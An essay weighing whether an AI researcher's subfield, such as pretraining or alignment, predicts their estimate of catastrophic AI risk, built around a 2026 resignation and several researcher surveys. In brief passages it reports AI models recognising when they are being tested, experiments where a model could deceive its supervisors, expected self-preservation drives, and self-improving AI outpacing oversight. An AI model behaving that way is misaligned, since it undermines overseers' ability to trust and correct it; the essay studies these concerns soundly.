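# Does a researcher's subfield predict their view of AI risk? Pretraining, alignment and the argument from relevant expertise

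## The argument that a critic works in the wrong field

AI researchers disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. When one of them warns that it could, someone might reply that the researcher works on, for example, making AI systems more capable and has never studied how to control them. This is an instance of the expertise-relevance argument, which holds that a speaker's claim about AI risk deserves less weight because it falls outside their specialty. Whether that is good reasoning depends partly on what the specialties are and how much they differ.

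### How a laboratory builds a model

Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, build frontier models (the most capable of their time) in stages. Pretraining is the first and largest stage. A language model is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters. In pretraining, the developers run the model over a very large body of text, and at each point it assigns a probability to every fragment of text that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the fragment that did come next. The penalty is about 0.69 if that probability was 50%, and about 3.0 if it was 5%. The program adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this process many times.

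A model learns the rules of grammar and the facts of chemistry because they help with prediction, without anyone typing them in, and the developers find out afterwards what it has learned. Jakub Pachocki, who leads research at OpenAI, has made this point about his company's work. According to Infostart's *„Az emberiség jövőjét teszik kockára az AI vezető fejlesztői”* (2026), a Hungarian news report, he described such systems as grown more than designed, and the training of large models as an experiment whose outcome sometimes surprises the people running it.

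A model fresh from pretraining continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions or refuse requests, so developers train it further. They show it examples of good answers and also use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. In one version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and that prediction becomes the score. In another, the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

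Testing comes next, although in practice it runs alongside training. Staff measure what the model can do, look for dangerous skills such as breaking into computer systems, and try to provoke it into behaving badly before the public can use it.

### Who does what

A pretraining researcher works on questions like which text to include and in what proportions, how to arrange the network, and why a run across thousands of chips has gone wrong. Much of the work is trying a change on a small model and guessing whether it will help a big one. For example, Fortune (2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who joined Anthropic's pretraining team in 2026, had an AI coding agent spend two days modifying the training code for a small language model. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, and Karpathy said the same changes cut the training time of a larger model by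 11%. This is capabilities research, which aims chiefly to make AI systems able to do more, and doing it doesn't require a view about extinction.

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and to check that they do. Some devise training methods. Others construct situations in which a model could score well by deceiving its supervisors, and watch what it does. Interpretability researchers record the numbers that pass through a model's network, try to match patterns in them to concepts, and then alter a pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Safeguards researchers build barriers in case a model or its user does something harmful anyway, such as filters that block requests for help with weapons and monitors that track what an AI agent does on a computer. Some of the people who shape a model's behaviour mostly write and think.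 Joe Carlsmith, for example, moved from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to Anthropic to help design Claude's character and its "constitution", the document that sets out how Claude should behave.

The borders between these fields are less firm than the job titles suggest. RLHF, a method for getting a model to do what people want, is alignment research by definition, yet AI Productivity's *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic, Third Senior OpenAI Figure to Make the Switch* credits it with making ChatGPT useful, because it taught the model to follow instructions. It made the product both better aligned and more capable in the sense customers care about. A pretraining team that strips recipes for pathogens out of its data is doing safeguards work. One team uses a test of hacking skill to measure progress, while another uses the same test to look for danger. Knowing that someone works on pretraining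 therefore helps you judge what they are probably good at much more than what they don't know.

### The Coxon resignation

The argument came to public attention after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years doing pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability, and "self-improving" means that it would build its own successors.) He added that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

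Coxon's position was narrower than the headlines suggested. He called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure of the race, and he objected to private companies making such a decision by themselves. But he did not call the work fake, a point Stanciuc (2026) makes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes him telling CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", and reports that he feared a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it.

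Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered the next day. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He estimated the chance at more than 10% within the next decade and said that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". In a follow-up reproduced in NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, he called the risk from present models low and said his worry, like Coxon's, was superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself.

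The two men did not say quite the same thing. Coxon's most famous sentence is a report of what other people believe; it carries no number, and it runs to about 2030. Hubinger confirmed the report and then added a personal probability over a longer period. Still, the overlap is large, and it matters for the expertise-relevance argument because Hubinger's specialty is alignment. Someone who sets Coxon's warning aside because he trained models for a living has Hubinger's to deal with next. (Other staff at both companies also backed Coxon in public.)

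Coxon worked in pretraining rather than alignment, but his interest in the danger of AI predated that specialty. The fullest account of his career is Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a profile that draws on an interview with him. He won medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, studied mathematics at Cambridge, tried commodity trading, and joined OpenAI in 2023 through a six-month residency for people who had not worked in AI before. There he specialised in pretraining. A friend recalled urging him to leave it on the grounds that it could be dangerous for the world, but he stayed. Will DePue, a former colleague, described him as a "normal researcher" who was not especially vocal about safety. Yet while still at school, Coxon had read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which did much to popularise the fear of runaway AI.

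The Free Press Journal credits Coxon as a co-author of OpenAI research on interpretability and reports that he switched from training models to safety research at Anthropic a week before he resigned. The newspaper names no paper and gives no source for the co-authorship. The switch has slightly better support, since the article links it to Coxon's remark that changing jobs had not lifted his "feeling of impending doom". Neither detail appears in Axios' *Scoop*, an interview he gave the day after he resigned, and both are best treated as unconfirmed. If they are true, his work on a published interpretability project would be real experience of a neighbouring field, but a week of safety research would not make him a safety researcher.

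### What Coxon's critics said

It is hard to find anyone prominent who explicitly told Coxon that a pretraining researcher has no standing to speak about extinction. The attacks that got attention were about other things.

Most of those who objected to the posts questioned Coxon's motives. Parker Thayer, a researcher who traced how the posts had spread, called them "the start of a VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" on behalf of regulation, and Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, replied that it was a "psy op". *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) sets out their reasoning, which is that fear leads to regulation, regulation shuts out smaller competitors, and two of the wealthy donors behind the groups that warn about AI are also investors in Anthropic. Coxon told Axios that he had nothing to gain from talking up Anthropic because he had left after four months, two months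 before any of his shares vested. This answers the charge that he stood to profit from Anthropic shares, but not the wider suspicion, because he still holds equity in OpenAI and Thayer was accusing a network of funders more than Coxon himself. According to the Hindustan Times profile, Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and only then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety, who quickly amplified his statements. Amplification by friends with large followings is consistent with a campaign, but also with friends helping him without one.

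Others focused on his manner or his record. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "doomer posting", and Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* emphasized that he had been at Anthropic for only months. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reported that a Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". One of the anonymous users quoted in The Indian Express' *‘Gambling with our lives’* complained that he had offered "zero solutions".

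The closest thing to a systematic count, Johnston's *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), also points this way. Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts from the weeks around the resignation and sorted those from several dozen hostile accounts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism (a movement that funds much AI safety work) a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising the testing organisation METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. None of these four is about what Coxon worked on. But Johnston chose the accounts because they were pushing a political message, so his sample would miss an engineer who quietly complained that pretraining researchers should stick to pretraining.

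Even so, there were published remarks that could support the objection, mostly in friendly coverage. "Jacob is building the brain," DePue told the profile's reporter. "Then someone else trains the brain on how to behave in the real world." DePue was explaining a job, but a reader could easily conclude that the person to ask about the brain's behavior is whoever does that later training.

The objection from Coxon's field is separate from the other attacks on him because different facts bear on it. If he was lying for money, his expertise is irrelevant. If four months was too short a time to learn what Anthropic's staff think, the problem is access, and three years there would have solved it. The objection from his field is about competence. On this view, even if he is sincere and had spent twenty years at the company, he would not be in a position to know whether he is right.

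### The argument in steps

Since no prominent critic has set the argument out, it has no standard wording. Its premises are roughly these:

1. The speaker's specialty is X.
2. The claim about risk belongs to field Y, and Y is not X.
3. An assertion from outside Y carries little or no weight on a question that belongs to Y.

Therefore the speaker's assertion carries little or no weight.

In Coxon's case, X is pretraining, Y is presumably alignment, and the claim is that AI could cause human extinction. The first premise is true of him. The second assumes that extinction claims belong to a particular field, which is less obvious than it sounds because they involve how fast AI will improve, how companies will behave under competition, what a hostile system could physically do, and whether anyone can align AI. The third is a rule about testimony, meaning a person's assertion treated as evidence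 that what they say is true.

The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises alone. A specialist in X is outside Y only if they haven't learned Y as well, and some people learn a second field. It therefore matters whether Coxon did the interpretability work, which is unconfirmed. If he did, premise 1 would still be true, but the conclusion would not follow without further argument about how much he had learned.

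The conclusion is also limited to Coxon's assertion and doesn't address his reasons. He told Axios that models recognising when they are being tested is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Other people can check whether models do that, and if they do, it doesn't matter who pointed it out.

People often move, without saying so, from the premise that a speaker's assertion carries no weight to the conclusion that the claim is probably false. This doesn't follow. Suppose a stranger on a bus, who has no medical training, tells you that the mole on your arm is cancerous. You may be right to ignore him, but the mole is as likely to be cancerous as it was before he spoke, and if it was already worrying, you should still see a doctor. His testimony would be evidence against cancer only if he were more likely to sound the alarm when there is no danger than when there is. That might be true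 of somebody, but working in pretraining is no evidence of it. Someone who thought extinction from AI very unlikely before reading Coxon's posts may still think so for the reasons they already had, but Coxon's job isn't an additional reason.

### Two questions that come apart

The argument involves an empirical question and an epistemological one. The empirical question is whether researchers in different parts of AI assess catastrophic risk differently, and if so why. The epistemological question is when a speaker's specialty justifies giving their claim less weight. People easily move from one to the other ("the alignment people are all worried and the pretraining people aren't, so..."), but answering either question doesn't answer the other.

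Suppose, using invented numbers, that a perfect survey found alignment researchers putting the chance of extinction at 20% on average and pretraining researchers at 5%. The alignment researchers may have learned something about AI systems that the pretraining researchers have had no occasion to learn. Or people who were already frightened of AI may have gone into alignment for that reason, which would be a selection effect, a difference that comes from who joins a group rather than from what members learn there. The survey averages would be the same either way, but only the first explanation would give anyone a reason to prefer the alignment researchers' figure. Identical averages wouldn't show that specialty is irrelevant either, since two groups can agree because both understand the matter, or because neither does and they influence each other's opinions.

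The reverse doesn't work either. Even if everyone accepted that only alignment researchers deserve a hearing on extinction, we still wouldn't know whether pretraining researchers disagree with them. If the two groups agree, excluding the pretraining researchers changes very little, because the alignment researchers say much the same thing. Coxon and Hubinger are a small example of this.

The significance of a pretraining researcher's warning depends partly on how many others in that job would give it. Coxon says that fear is common among the people building AI and that many of them voice it only in private. He is well placed to observe his colleagues, but his impression can't establish how common that fear is. That would take a survey asking a large number of researchers what they work on and what they expect.

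## What surveys show about researchers' fields and their risk estimates

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is a small survey, but it comes closest to comparing specialties directly. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and got 111 responses (about 10%). Most of the people he emailed had published at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. He also emailed around 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts, and the safety researchers in ERA:AI, a Cambridge fellowship programme that supported the study.

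He asked respondents what best described their current work: academic research in AI, engineering or research in industry, or AI safety. They also rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Several concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the questionnaire defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. These are the average ratings for eight of the nine; the omitted statement was about whether AI systems might deserve moral concern.

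| Statement (shortened) | Safety | Academic | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
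| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

When asked whether the risks are overstated, the safety researchers averaged about halfway between "strongly disagree" and "disagree", while the other two groups averaged slightly on the agreeing side of neutral.

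But the three groups give nearly the same rating in the table's row on self-preservation, the idea that an advanced system will try to keep itself running whatever its goal. This is one of the central worries in alignment research. The groups disagree more about whether existing methods can produce AGI at all. The typical academic in this sample finds it fairly plausible that an advanced AI would resist being switched off, but doubts that anyone currently knows how to build one. If so, much of the disagreement is about how far present methods will go, which is a question about capabilities that pretraining researchers work on.

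Averages can't show whether the same individuals hold both views, but Field also looked at how individual answers went together and found two clusters. In the first, which he calls "AI as controllable tool", people who called the risks overstated also tended to think of future AIs as tools without goals and to believe they could be switched off. In the second, "AI as uncontrollable agent", people who expected AIs to have self-preservation drives tended to say that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

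Whether respondents call the risk "overstated" also depends on what they have heard other people claim. Two researchers who both put the chance of catastrophe at 5% could answer differently if one works among people who say 50% and the other among people who say zero. Across the whole sample, 43% agreed that the risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both. A rating of 3.57 therefore doesn't imply any particular probability, let alone a low one.

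### How many people the averages describe

Field doesn't report how many people are in each group. The estimates below are inferred from his published figures.

He gives the career shares as 66.3% academic, 16.3% industry, 9.3% safety and 8.1% other, and labels the chart as covering 111 people. But no whole number of academics out of 111 gives 66.3% (73 would be 65.8%, and 74 would be 66.7%). All four shares do fit a total of 86 people (57, 14, 8 and 7). He also mentions that 87 respondents reached the final third of the survey. The most likely explanation is that the career question came late and about a fifth of the respondents had dropped out by then.

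The averages also support this. If seven people each give a whole-number rating, their average must be a multiple of one seventh, and all nine of the safety researchers' averages are (for example, 1.57 is 11/7 and 3.71 is 26/7). The averages don't fit eight people. By the same test, the industry averages fit 14 people and the academic averages fit 55. So probably seven safety researchers rated the statements, and an eighth gave a career but skipped them.

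Even a sample of seven can be informative when the answers are this similar. The seven ratings add up to 11, so at least three people must have answered "strongly disagree". But one more safety researcher who strongly agreed would have raised the average from 1.57 to 2.00.

We can put this more exactly by roughly estimating the standard error of each group's average. This is the typical distance between that average and the one you would get by asking everyone in the group, provided that you picked respondents at random. It equals the standard deviation of the answers divided by the square root of the number of people who answered. Field gives standard deviations only for the whole sample, and for the "overstated" question it is 1.19. Dividing by the square root of 7 gives 0.45 for the safety researchers. The same calculation gives 0.32 for industry and 0.16 for academics.

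The gap between safety researchers and academics is 1.70 points, with a standard error of about 0.48 (the square root of 0.45² + 0.16²). The gap is more than three times its standard error, so chance alone would rarely produce it. The gap between academics and industry is 0.30 with a standard error of 0.36, which is no evidence of a difference. Safety researchers are 1.17 points above academics on whether existing methods can produce AGI, a gap of about two and a half standard errors. That is worth taking seriously, but it is weaker evidence than it would be alone, because a gap could have appeared by chance on any of nine statements.

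The near-agreement about self-preservation is the least certain of these results. The difference is 0.36, with a standard error of about 0.41, so the true gap could be zero or a whole point. The sample rules out a very large disagreement but is too small to show that the groups agree.

These calculations assume that respondents were selected at random, but they weren't. Most of the safety researchers came through the same fellowship, so they shared a programme, probably a reading list, and enough interest in AI risk to join. A standard error doesn't measure how closely seven such people resemble alignment researchers at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The survey supports the unsurprising conclusion that people who join a safety fellowship reject the idea that catastrophic risk is overstated much more firmly than other machine-learning researchers do.

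Field also asked how well respondents knew certain terms, but his abstract misstates one of the results. It says that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue similar sub-goals, such as staying switched on. In the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew the term well or fairly well. Those who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Field's conclusion calls this connection strong, but the correlation was only −0.23, which means that familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers.

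He also tested the effect of exposure by randomly assigning respondents to read one of four short passages. Three were warnings about technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. After this reading, which is far less exposure than a career provides, views shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough to distinguish from noise.

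### The largest samples

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has run four much bigger surveys of people who publish at leading AI venues. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the earlier rounds, which had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the 2023 round of their survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They surveyed researchers who had published in the previous year at any of six venues, and gave each person only some of the questions to keep the questionnaire short. One question was how likely it was that further progress in AI would lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public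 Event* (2026). The mean is so much higher than the median because a minority gave very large numbers.

Within that sample, the reported median is 5% both for respondents in academia and for those in industry. It is 9% for people who had thought a lot about the question and 5% for those who had thought about it little. These subgroup figures are unconfirmed, so they are weak evidence. If they are right, they fit Field's results, which also showed no distinguishable difference between academics and industry staff. The difference between 5% and 9% is much smaller than the one Field found between his seven safety researchers and everyone else, but many people who have thought hard about extinction don't work on alignment.

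This survey may allow a comparison by subfield. Grace and colleagues asked respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest, to find out whether progress in that area had sped up. Anyone with the individual answers could match each respondent's area to their estimate of extinction risk. That would be more informative than the split between academia and industry, although the area a person has worked in longest is not always their current one.

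AI Impacts sent out the fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the details. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment had risen from 5% to 10%.

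The median doubled from 5% to 10% in a year, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People asked for a probability tend to pick round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small share of the sample changes its mind. In 2023, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. In the later round, 51% did, pooling three versions of the question. Researchers had become somewhat more worried, and the share answering at least 10% had passed half, which is enough to bring the median to 10%.

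Respondents also expected powerful AI sooner. The date by which they gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2047 to 2042. For the next five years, 34% preferred faster development, 34% preferred slower development, and 29% preferred the current pace.

Portfolio repeats a warning from AI Impacts that researchers at the frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues used to collect email addresses. People who do large-scale pretraining are concentrated at those companies, so this gap matters more for the present question than any of these numbers.

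### What the wording does to the numbers

The AI Impacts question asks about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so respondents should also count outcomes in which people survive but lose all control over their future. Retellings tend to leave out the second part. In *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher told the Washington State broadcaster TVW that, if development continues, the median researcher sees "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that building superintelligence with current methods would end in catastrophe. His number is right for the 2024 round, but it covers disempowerment as well as death. Newspapers had done much the same with the previous round. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recalls a run of headlines about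 a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

In defence of its figures, AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that everyone who finished the survey answered two of four differently worded questions about outcomes of roughly this kind. In 2023, three of the wordings gave a median of 5% and the fourth gave 10%. This is decent evidence that the typical researcher's answer isn't zero, whichever wording is used. But the median also differed as much between wordings in 2023 as it did between 2023 and 2024.

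Wording has a much larger effect on other subjects. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would outperform people at every task, and others when every occupation would become fully automatable, which is nearly the same event. Respondents gave even odds of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. Grace and colleagues also found that people expected machines to surpass humans at every task in 17 years when they had to name a year for a given probability, but in 34 years when they had to name a probability for a given year.

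Surveys also give a different picture when they ask about priorities instead of probabilities. Portfolio mentions a study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. A researcher could consistently think that AI has a 10% chance of ending civilisation and still worry mostly about disinformation.

Comparing one survey's figure for alignment researchers with another survey's figure for AI researchers in general doesn't reliably show an effect of specialty. People make this comparison with a 2021 survey by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, many of them at safety organisations, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because of too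 little technical safety research and then because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%.

Those numbers are several times the 5% from AI Impacts, and some of the gap surely reflects a real difference in opinion. But a future "drastically less valuable than it could have been" includes outcomes in which nobody dies and humanity wastes most of its opportunities. Bensinger also had no comparison group, so nobody knows how 44 ordinary machine-learning researchers would have answered the same two questions in 2021. Field's survey had faults, but every group in it responded to the same statements.

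### Who answers

About nine in ten of the people Field and AI Impacts invited gave no usable reply. Their views may differ from those of the researchers who did, because someone who is frightened of AI has more reason to fill in a survey about it than someone who finds the subject silly.

Plausible differences in response rates could change the result substantially. In the 2024 round, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to the worst outcomes. If researchers with that opinion were twice as likely to reply as researchers without it, the true share among everyone invited would be about 34%. If they were half as likely to reply, perhaps because they were busy or had tired of the subject, it would be about 68%.

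In the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 survey, Korzekwa and his co-authors report that they looked for participation bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This makes it less likely that some kinds of researcher were heavily overrepresented. It doesn't rule out that the more worried researchers within each group responded more often, because the views of those who didn't respond are unknown.

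The audience at a Harvard event about existential risk from AI was an extreme case of self-selection. Before the event, the organisers asked them the AI Impacts question with an extra phrase added. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean answer of 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. The added phrase and the gap of more than two years may explain some of the difference, but the main reason is probably that people who attend such an event already think an existential catastrophe is likely.

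If worried people are twice as likely to answer in every field, all the estimates will be too high, but the ranking of the fields may still be right. A bias that differs between specialties could distort the ranking, and Field's recruitment makes such a bias likely. Most of his safety researchers heard about the survey as members of the programme that supported it, while most of his academics got an email from someone they didn't know.

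### Recent surveys that pool the specialties

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. More recent surveys, some with larger samples, mostly report results for AI experts as a single group.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk in late 2025. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each risk, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm. The top level, "catastrophic", meant for example more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a civilisational scale to things like democracy.

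Assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. It gave AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or designing weapons, a 21.5% chance. Even assuming practical countermeasures, it put five risks above 10%. These figures aren't comparable with the 5% or 10% from AI Impacts, because a loss of $100 billion, roughly the cost of a very bad hurricane, counts as catastrophic harm. An expert could be nearly certain of a loss that size and still think extinction absurd.

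These are averages over the whole panel, so they don't show whether its alignment researchers were more worried than its lawyers or engineers. The final round is also a poor place to look for such a difference, because by then each expert had seen everyone else's reasoning and had a chance to move towards it. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, and if it records each person's specialty, it would be better to compare the fields using first-round answers.

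Other polls from the autumn of 2026 are smaller and less rigorous. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, describes one that Cybernews ran in early October, a month after Coxon resigned. It surveyed 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI. Asked whether a system able to improve itself could become a major risk to humanity within five years, 30.4% called it very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible, and only 7.8% not plausible at all. But 52.4% thought that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, so at least some of the researchers who found the risk plausible must also think this. That slightly complicates the simple reading of Field's table, that the people who doubt current methods lead to AGI are the ones who don't worry.

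The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the most pessimistic answers, between 60% and 80%, came from three professors of mathematics at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg. Others thought the risk low and the evidence very weak, and some declined to give a number because too little is known. The three professors are colleagues and may well have influenced one another, so their answers don't show that mathematicians in general are pessimistic. But they do show that very high estimates can come from people whose academic title is in neither pretraining nor alignment.

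### Industry is not pretraining

One small survey and some weaker evidence suggest that self-described safety researchers are more worried about AI risk than other AI researchers. Whether someone works at a university or a company seems to make little difference. Large-scale pretraining happens in companies, but company researchers are far too broad a category for this second finding to show how pretraining researchers view the risk.

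One option in Field's survey was "Industry engineer or researcher in AI/ML/related field". Someone who tunes a supermarket's demand forecasts or builds fraud detectors for a bank could choose it. His averages are consistent with 14 people having chosen this option, and quite possibly none of them had pretrained a large language model. The AI Impacts samples are large enough to include some people who have, but the surveys could not reach anyone who had stopped publishing at the six venues.

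The survey categories also overlap. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at a company, but on Field's form he would presumably have chosen "AI safety researcher or professional", which removes one worried person from the industry group. If most alignment researchers at the laboratories would do the same, "industry" in a survey like this means company staff who don't work on safety, and the results will understate how worried company staff are as a whole. A survey that asks only about the type of employer would count Hubinger as industry, and his answer would raise the industry estimate. Two surveys could therefore question the same people, with the same opinions, and report different levels of worry in industry.

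If a survey had included Coxon in August 2026, it would have counted him as one more industry researcher. Readers could not tell from an industry average whether he was unusual among pretraining staff or whether half his team agreed with him.

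## What is known about pretraining and alignment staff inside the laboratories

Nobody appears to have published a survey asking the pretraining and alignment teams at one company how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, though a company could have surveyed its own staff privately. The closest public survey is an anonymous questionnaire for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, developed it with Coventry University. It covers what concerns employees could raise, what stops them from speaking up, and what happens when someone does. The listed topics don't include the probability of catastrophe, and respondents don't have to name their employer, so AIWI's planned report is unlikely to compare teams.

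### Laboratory researchers and academics

The best indirect evidence is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), for which Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. The interviews covered whether AI systems will take over AI research, each one building a better successor, and what would follow if they did. This is a narrower subject than catastrophe in general.

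Twenty of the 25 named this as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so people at more than one kind of employer shared the worry. The groups differed more over how hard it would be to achieve. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path through incremental improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. Most of those who accepted that AI might improve itself but weren't very concerned about it were academics. There were exceptions in both groups. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, and one laboratory researcher expected the change to be gradual.

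Participants explained the divide in several ways. Laboratory staff said they regularly discussed self-improving AI at work and that their leaders encouraged it. One former laboratory researcher had watched progress overturn one set of sceptical arguments after another. A doctoral student said that an academic who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some participants pointed out that believers tend to leave universities for laboratories, and the more sceptical ones added that companies dependent on investors have a reason to exaggerate.

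Field's earlier survey found no distinguishable difference between academics and people in industry. This is compatible with the interview results because the survey's industry category was much broader than the interviews' "frontier company" category, which included only xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The study can't separate pretraining researchers from alignment researchers, because its list of participants describes all eleven current and former frontier staff as "Research Scientist". The sample may also over-represent alignment researchers, since Field and colleagues found ten of the 25 participants through personal recommendations and through contacts from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Field alone devised the categories for the answers, Claude sorted some of the interviews into them, and nobody measured how closely a second reader would have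 agreed. Only seven participants were current laboratory staff, so a couple of different volunteers could have changed the results for this group.

### The July 2026 letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which later passed 1,300 signatures. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

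Someone could sign this without thinking that catastrophe is likely. The passages quoted in ACS's *'Superhuman' AI agents are actively stealing your data* are about having "the option to buy time" and contain no probability. The Decoder noted that the signatories don't agree with one another. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic commented that he didn't consider the current pace dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were the most likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, who works in operations at Anthropic, called the industry's course "insane and suicidal".

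Signing was also fairly safe at two of the companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that both endorsed the letter and that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said his company had helped shape its language. A signature that risked the signer's job would be better evidence of strong feeling.

The signatories could list their roles, but most gave nothing useful. The GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the names on the first day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). These are the totals for the four largest employers, with a hand count of job titles containing "pretraining" or "alignment" (including one "misalignment").

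| Employer | Signatories | "Pretraining" in title | "Alignment" in title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 1 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 330 | 6 | 5 |
| Google | 191 | 0 | 2 |
| Meta | 62 | 0 | 2 |

That makes 18 of the 867 people who gave their names. Most of the others listed only an employer or a title like "Member of Technical Staff", which could describe almost any technical job. Coxon himself listed only "Anthropic", as did Samuel Marks, who heads a safety team there. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, is listed as a member of technical staff, and his field is clear only because he mentioned it in a comment.

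At least nine people with pretraining jobs signed, so support for a way to slow down isn't limited to alignment researchers. But the count doesn't show which team's members were more likely to sign, because the companies don't publish team sizes. If OpenAI had three times as many pretraining researchers as alignment researchers, its five alignment signatures and six pretraining signatures would mean that alignment researchers signed at two and a half times the rate. If the teams were the same size, the rates would be nearly equal.

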